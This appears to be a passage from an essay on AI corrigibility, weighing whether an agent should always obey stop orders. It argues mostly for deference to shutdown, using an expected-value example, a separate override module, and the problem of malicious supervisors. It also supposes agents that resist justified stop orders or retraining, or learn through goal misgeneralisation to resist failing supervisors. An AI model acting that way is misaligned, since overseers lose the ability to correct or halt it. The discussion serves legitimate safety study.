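Wrongly resisting a stop order can also do far more harm than wrongly obeying one. Suppose a working agent gains 1 from each task, and its supervisor wrongly stops one task in ten. If the agent always obeys, it loses an average of 0.1 per task to these mistakes. A faulty agent that resists a justified stop order loses 50. Obeying every stop order is then better if the chance of a fault is more than about one in 500. Neth makes the related point that when actions are irreversible, a single failure to defer could be catastrophic, even if the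 agent defers nearly all the time.

A simple shutdown mechanism is also easier to verify than an agent's whole view of what people want. Carey argues for a small, separate module that can override the agent even if much of the rest of the system is faulty. The agent must have no incentive to remove or avoid the module.

Unconditional deference, however, gives up the benefits that Milli and colleagues found in disobedience, and the extra payoff from the assistant's private knowledge in the file example. It can also give control to the wrong person. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when the car is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

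Designers can deal with the case of the child by deciding in advance who has authority over the car. The car then needs to recognise its owner, but it doesn't have to judge whether the owner is driving well enough to deserve control. Designers can also define "stop" as a safe procedure, such as pulling over, so that obeying doesn't leave the car in the fast lane.

A harder objection is that a supervisor may be malicious, or may order something that harms other people. This is a strong argument against obeying every order, but a weaker one against accepting every order to stop, because an agent can refuse a harmful task and still let its supervisor shut it down. Accepting retraining is harder to justify, since a bad supervisor could use it to remove the agent's reasons for refusing. Protection against that has to come from limits on the supervisor's power, such as requiring a second person's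 approval. If the agent decided for itself which corrections were legitimate, its own judgement would again be the only safeguard.

The case for unconditional deference is therefore strongest for orders to stop and weakest for instructions about how to do the task. It is less clear how to train an agent to treat the two differently. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make an agent's acceptance of correction stable. But goal misgeneralisation could affect this training too. An agent trained only with competent supervisors might learn to accept shutdown from people who are good at the task, and then resist a supervisor whose demonstrations have started to fail.
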